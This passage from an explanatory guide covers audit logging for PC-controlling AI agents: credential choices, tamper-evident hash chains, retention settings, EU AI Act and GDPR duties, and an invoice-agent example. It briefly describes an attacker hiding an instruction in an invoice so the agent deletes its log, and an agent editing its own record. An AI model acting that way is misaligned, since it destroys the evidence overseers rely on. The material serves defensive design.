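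Suppose the owner sets up the invoice agent to use their own login and shares it with a temporary worker, who sometimes needs to start a late batch. The worker isn't allowed to change supplier records. But if the worker asks the agent to update Harlow's bank details, the agent opens the accounting program with the owner's access. The program accepts the change and records it in its history under the owner's name.

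Copilot Studio links a run to the worker who started it, so an investigator can identify the right person by comparing the run record with the record that names the owner. After the run record expires, only the owner's name remains.

The alternative is end-user credentials, where the agent uses the login of the person talking to it. Each user then needs their own access to the PC. If the accounting program takes its permissions from the Windows login, it would refuse the worker's request. But many programs have a separate sign-in screen, and if the maker has stored one username and password for it, the books could still show the same name for everybody. The firm can check this by having two employees each enter a dummy invoice through the agent.

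| Login the agent uses | What the firm can learn from the name on an entry | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's own | Very little, because the maker, the agent or another user could have made it | Everyone who can use the agent gets the maker's access |
| The end user's own | Whose access the agent or person used | It doesn't separate the agent's typing from the person's |
| An account used only by the agent | That the agent made the entry | It doesn't show who started the run |

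An administrator can block makers from using their own credentials across an entire environment, where a firm keeps a group of agents and their data. Microsoft says the change applies to all existing agents there, usually within a minute. Agents that run on a schedule or in the background then fail because nobody is there to sign in. An administrator who made this change at five o'clock to deal with the temporary worker would also stop that evening's invoice run.

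The evening run therefore needs the third arrangement, in which the maker connects the tool to the PC through a limited account created for the agent. The firm should also restrict who can start or edit the agent, because those people can still use its permissions.

Cowork's session records identify the user's account, but that may not establish who gave an instruction. In March 2026, the security firm Pluto Security examined Claude Desktop on a Mac and found that its local logs didn't distinguish commands sent from a phone from those typed at the computer. If a bookkeeper denied starting a task, these logs wouldn't show whether someone else had started it at an unlocked office computer. Cowork has changed a lot since then, so a firm should check the current logs by sending one test task from each device and comparing the records.

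### Keeping the log out of reach

The people whose actions are recorded in this trail may have reasons to change it. If someone changed the log to show that the agent typed €1,840, for example, the accounting program would appear to have caused the error, and nobody would ask about the consultant's new instructions.

The agent shouldn't be able to write to the stored log. An agent that controls a PC can usually open any folder its login can open, including the log's folder if the log is kept under the same login. An attacker could then hide an instruction in an invoice to make the agent delete the log.

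Pluto Security found that any program on the Mac could read Claude Desktop's local log files. The same file permissions let the account that owns the files change them, so an agent working under that account could in principle edit its own record. Copies in Dataverse or on Anthropic's servers are safer, as long as the agent's account cannot change them.

The firm also has to restrict what each person can do. The bookkeeper needs to read the log but has no reason to edit it. The consultant may need to change the agent, but someone else should control the logging settings. Otherwise, the consultant could turn off logging before a run or set a retention period so short that the evidence disappears.

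### How a hash chain reveals a change

In the hash chains mentioned earlier, a computer calculates each entry's fingerprint, or hash, from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint.

The calculation below is much simpler than a real hash but works the same way. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the numbers in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. For the first entry, the previous fingerprint is zero.

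| Log entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Click 412, 371 | 0 × 7 + 412 + 371 = 783 | 783 |
| Type "1480.00" | 783 × 7 + 1480 = 6961 | 961 |
| Click 918, 640 | 961 × 7 + 918 + 640 = 8285 | 285 |

If someone changes the amount in the second entry to 1840, the calculation gives 783 × 7 + 1840 = 7321, so the fingerprint should be 321. The log still has 961, which exposes the change.

The person could replace 961 with 321, but then the third entry would no longer match. Its calculation would give 321 × 7 + 918 + 640 = 3805, which makes its fingerprint 805 instead of 285. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate every fingerprint from the second entry onwards.

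Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can do that, so the firm needs to keep the final fingerprint, 285, somewhere that person can't reach. A digital signature serves the same purpose if the person doesn't have the signing key.

The three-digit version is too weak for real use. Changing the amount to 2480 would give 7961 and leave the fingerprint at 961, so nobody would notice the change. The software that Nian and colleagues tested uses SHA-256, a standard method with about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different entries with the same fingerprint.

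Microsoft's instructions for the advanced log don't mention hash chains. A small firm can get some of the same protection by exporting the log each morning and calculating a SHA-256 fingerprint of the file, which Windows can do without extra software. The bookkeeper could email the fingerprint to the firm's outside accountant. If the file didn't match that fingerprint six weeks later, the firm would know the file had changed since the export.

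### What a hash chain does not prove

An intact chain doesn't prove that the log contains every action. If the agent clicked Save twice and the software recorded only one click, the log's entries would still form a valid chain.

Nian and colleagues point out that a stage missing from the log may never have happened, or the system may have failed to record it. Start and end markers can help distinguish the two cases. If the log contains "Invoice 17 started" but no matching end marker, the bookkeeper knows to check that invoice.

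Someone could also cut entries off the end. In the example, removing the third entry would leave two that still match. The firm would notice only if it had kept the final fingerprint or the number of entries elsewhere.

The chain also preserves errors that were there from the start. If the log recorded a click as "Done" when the accounting program had ignored it, the chain would protect that misleading entry too. Sealing a log also can't show that nobody changed it earlier. Someone could have edited the log overnight, before the morning export.

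### When a log takes the place of accountability

Even a complete and protected log may not help Harlow, which can't see it. Shi and DiFranzo argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) that a log is only one part of accountability. They checked which controls a reader could identify in 63 public documents about AI agents, made up of 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks.

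| Control | Clearly visible | Partly visible | Unclear | Visibly absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring or traces of actions | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Independent validation | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery or rollback | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A way to contest an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

The three middle controls didn't apply to one document. Only one document described a clear way to contest an action, and it was a general guide to designing AI systems that people can challenge rather than a description of a working agent.

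Many documents were classed as "partly visible" because they mentioned a control without explaining how it worked. For example, they might promise human review but not say whether it came before or after the action. Shi and DiFranzo didn't count retrying a failed task as recovery, or automatically count a second call to the same model as independent validation.

These figures measure what the documents disclose. They don't show how many agents have these controls, because companies may use controls they haven't described publicly. Shi and DiFranzo also chose documents with plenty of technical detail rather than a representative sample, and one person did the main classification with no second person checking its consistency.

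The type of document may explain part of the gap. There is little reason to describe how a company handles complaints in a paper about a new coding agent. But the 17 sources that weren't research papers showed a similar pattern. Nine clearly described monitoring, but a checkpoint, independent validation and a way to contest an action were each described in only one. None clearly described recovery.

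Shi and DiFranzo argue that logging can become a substitute for accountability. When people stop watching an agent, someone still has to make sure its work is right. If the organisation provides only a log, users have to do this after the agent has acted, when it may be too late to prevent the damage. The organisation can point to its detailed records even though nobody had a chance to stop the error and the people affected cannot get it corrected.

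The audit doesn't show that organisations use logging in place of other controls. To test that, researchers would have to study how organisations handle real errors. But the invoice example shows how it could happen. The firm could have a protected record of all 480 actions and still have no pause before saving, no morning check and no one assigned to answer Harlow's letter, and more detailed logging wouldn't provide any of these.

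Harlow also illustrates a problem Shi and DiFranzo found for people outside the organisation. Thirty of the documents clearly acknowledged that agents can affect third parties, but they rarely explained how those people could find out about an action or challenge it. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving third parties an identifier for the action and a contact who can investigate it. Here, the invoice number is enough if someone at the firm can use it to find the run and has the authority to pay the missing €360.

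### How long to keep the record

Copilot Studio keeps its advanced log of a run for seven days by default, so the log is gone by the time Harlow's letter arrives after 42 days. The firm still has the PDF and the accounting entry. Depending on its settings, it may also have the ordinary transcript or a copy in Purview.

Microsoft lets an administrator set the advanced log's retention period to as much as 33,554,432 minutes, or about 64 years, or keep the logs forever by entering 0 or −1. An administrator could easily enter 0 to avoid keeping any logs and end up keeping all of them.

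How long to keep the agent's records depends on how long errors take to surface. If a firm pays its invoices after 30 days and suppliers send reminders two weeks later, the first complaint will arrive after about 44 days. Keeping the records for 90 days would leave time to investigate. An agent that only fills in a daily stock list might need a much shorter period, because someone would notice a mistake at the next count.

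Shi and DiFranzo suggest setting different retention periods for different kinds of action and preserving the relevant records when a dispute begins. The invoice firm could export the records of the Harlow run as soon as the letter arrives and let the others expire as usual. Whoever opens the post has to know that the export is urgent, particularly if the records are due to expire within days.

### What the EU AI Act requires

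The EU's AI Act has rules on logging and oversight, but they apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. One group, listed in Annex III, includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Another is AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery.

Copying supplier invoices into an accounting program isn't one of these uses, so the duties below don't cover the invoice agent. They could cover a similar agent that sorted job applications on the same PC, because the classification depends on what the system is for, not on whether it runs in the cloud or controls a mouse.

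In the Act, a provider is broadly the organisation that develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and a deployer is the organisation that uses it.

| Article | Who has to act | Main duty for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can monitor it, override its output and stop it safely |
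| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign capable people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the systems in Annex III, but the EU postponed them in July. They now start on 2 December 2027 for those systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the changes partly to delays in preparing the technical standards that companies need. Guidance published before July may still give the old date.

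#### Logging and log-keeping

The rule on the European Commission's *Article 12* page is quite general. The logs must help people identify risks, follow the system's performance after its release and monitor its operation. The article sets out specific fields only for certain biometric identification systems, whose logs must identify the people who verified the results. It has no such requirement for an agent that sorts job applications.

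*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary technical logs are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI work together on a high-risk task. It reasons that serious failures often come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercises, which a list of tool calls won't show. This is an interpretation of Article 12, which doesn't list such information. Even so, this information would be useful to an investigator, who could see that the consultant changed the instructions and that nobody was assigned to review the change.

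Both the provider and the deployer of an agent may have to keep logs. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the provider's duty under the EU AI Act, and Article 26 of the Act contains the deployer's. Each has to keep only the logs under its own control. With a cloud-hosted agent, the company that runs the servers may hold the session transcripts while the operator holds the logs in its own database.

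An operator can be both provider and deployer. The Act's definition of a provider includes an organisation that develops a system and puts it into service for its own use under its own name. A firm that built an agent in Copilot Studio to sort job applications might therefore have to meet both sets of duties, and should get legal advice before assuming that Microsoft is the provider.

Copilot Studio's seven-day default would be far too short for the logs of such an agent. Six months can be up to 184 days, so an administrator could set the retention period to 264,960 minutes. If the firm has only the default logs when the duties begin, it can't recover the missing months.

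#### Human oversight

According to activeMind.legal, Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to disregard or reverse its output and halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. Shutting down the PC while an agent is halfway through a form may not meet that standard. A firm planning a high-risk use would need more than the stop button on Copilot Studio's test screen.

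The system must also help these people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for concentrating on providers, because this doesn't adequately address how a system's design and the setting where people use it cause the bias. In the flight simulations described earlier, people missed more failures when they had other tasks to do. In an office, the operator rather than the provider decides whether the person watching the agent also has other work, such as answering email.

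Some of this is the deployer's own duty. The European Commission's *Article 26* page states that the people who oversee a high-risk system must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer would struggle to meet this requirement if its reviewer received questions from an agent but couldn't open the run. The deployer must also suspend the system if it has reason to think that following the instructions for use may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

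### Records about the people who work with the agent

Data-protection law, by contrast, restricts record-keeping. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to limit personal data to what it needs for a stated purpose and to delete or anonymise the data when that need ends. Unlike the AI Act's high-risk duties, these rules already apply to the invoice firm if it is in the EU, because its records contain information about identifiable people.

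Some of that information is about the bookkeeper. The run record can show when they answered the agent's questions and which errors they let through. If the firm plants known errors in a sample to test its review, the results also record the bookkeeper's performance. The bookkeeper might reasonably object if the owner collected this information to investigate wrong entries and later used it in a pay review.

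Shi and DiFranzo cite earlier research in which keeping records for accountability changed how people worked, raised concerns about surveillance and met with resistance. Only nine of the 63 documents in their audit dealt clearly with privacy or surveillance. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving each person access only to the parts of the record they need. The consultant could then see technical errors without seeing how quickly the bookkeeper replied, and Harlow could get an explanation of its own invoice without seeing any other supplier's.

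The AI Act allows for this conflict in Article 26, under which the six-month minimum applies unless other law, including data-protection law, provides otherwise. An employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Where the GDPR requires the deployer to carry out a data protection impact assessment (a written analysis of the risks to people's privacy), the deployer must use the information supplied by the provider.

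These parts of the AI Act don't apply to the invoice firm, but the firm would still be wise to tell the bookkeeper what the agent records, who can see the records and when the firm deletes them. It could also rule out using them for pay reviews.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records can conflict with the GDPR, but they don't establish which privacy measures would preserve enough evidence. The possibilities they mention include selective recording, redaction and cryptographic methods that protect a record while limiting what it reveals.

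If each entry in a hash-chained log contains the fingerprint of a screenshot instead of the image, the firm can delete the image after two weeks without breaking the chain. If a copy turns up later in an exported file, its fingerprint will show whether it matches the original. Fingerprints are less effective at hiding short pieces of text, because someone who had only the fingerprint of an invoice amount could try every likely amount until one matched.

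The firm also has to make sure that deletion works. When Pluto Security deleted a Cowork session in Claude Desktop, the screenshot files disappeared, but some full transcripts, which could also contain screenshots, stayed on the Mac. Once the retention period has ended, the invoice firm should check its own setup by looking for the dummy run in Copilot Studio, Purview, the morning exports and any backups.
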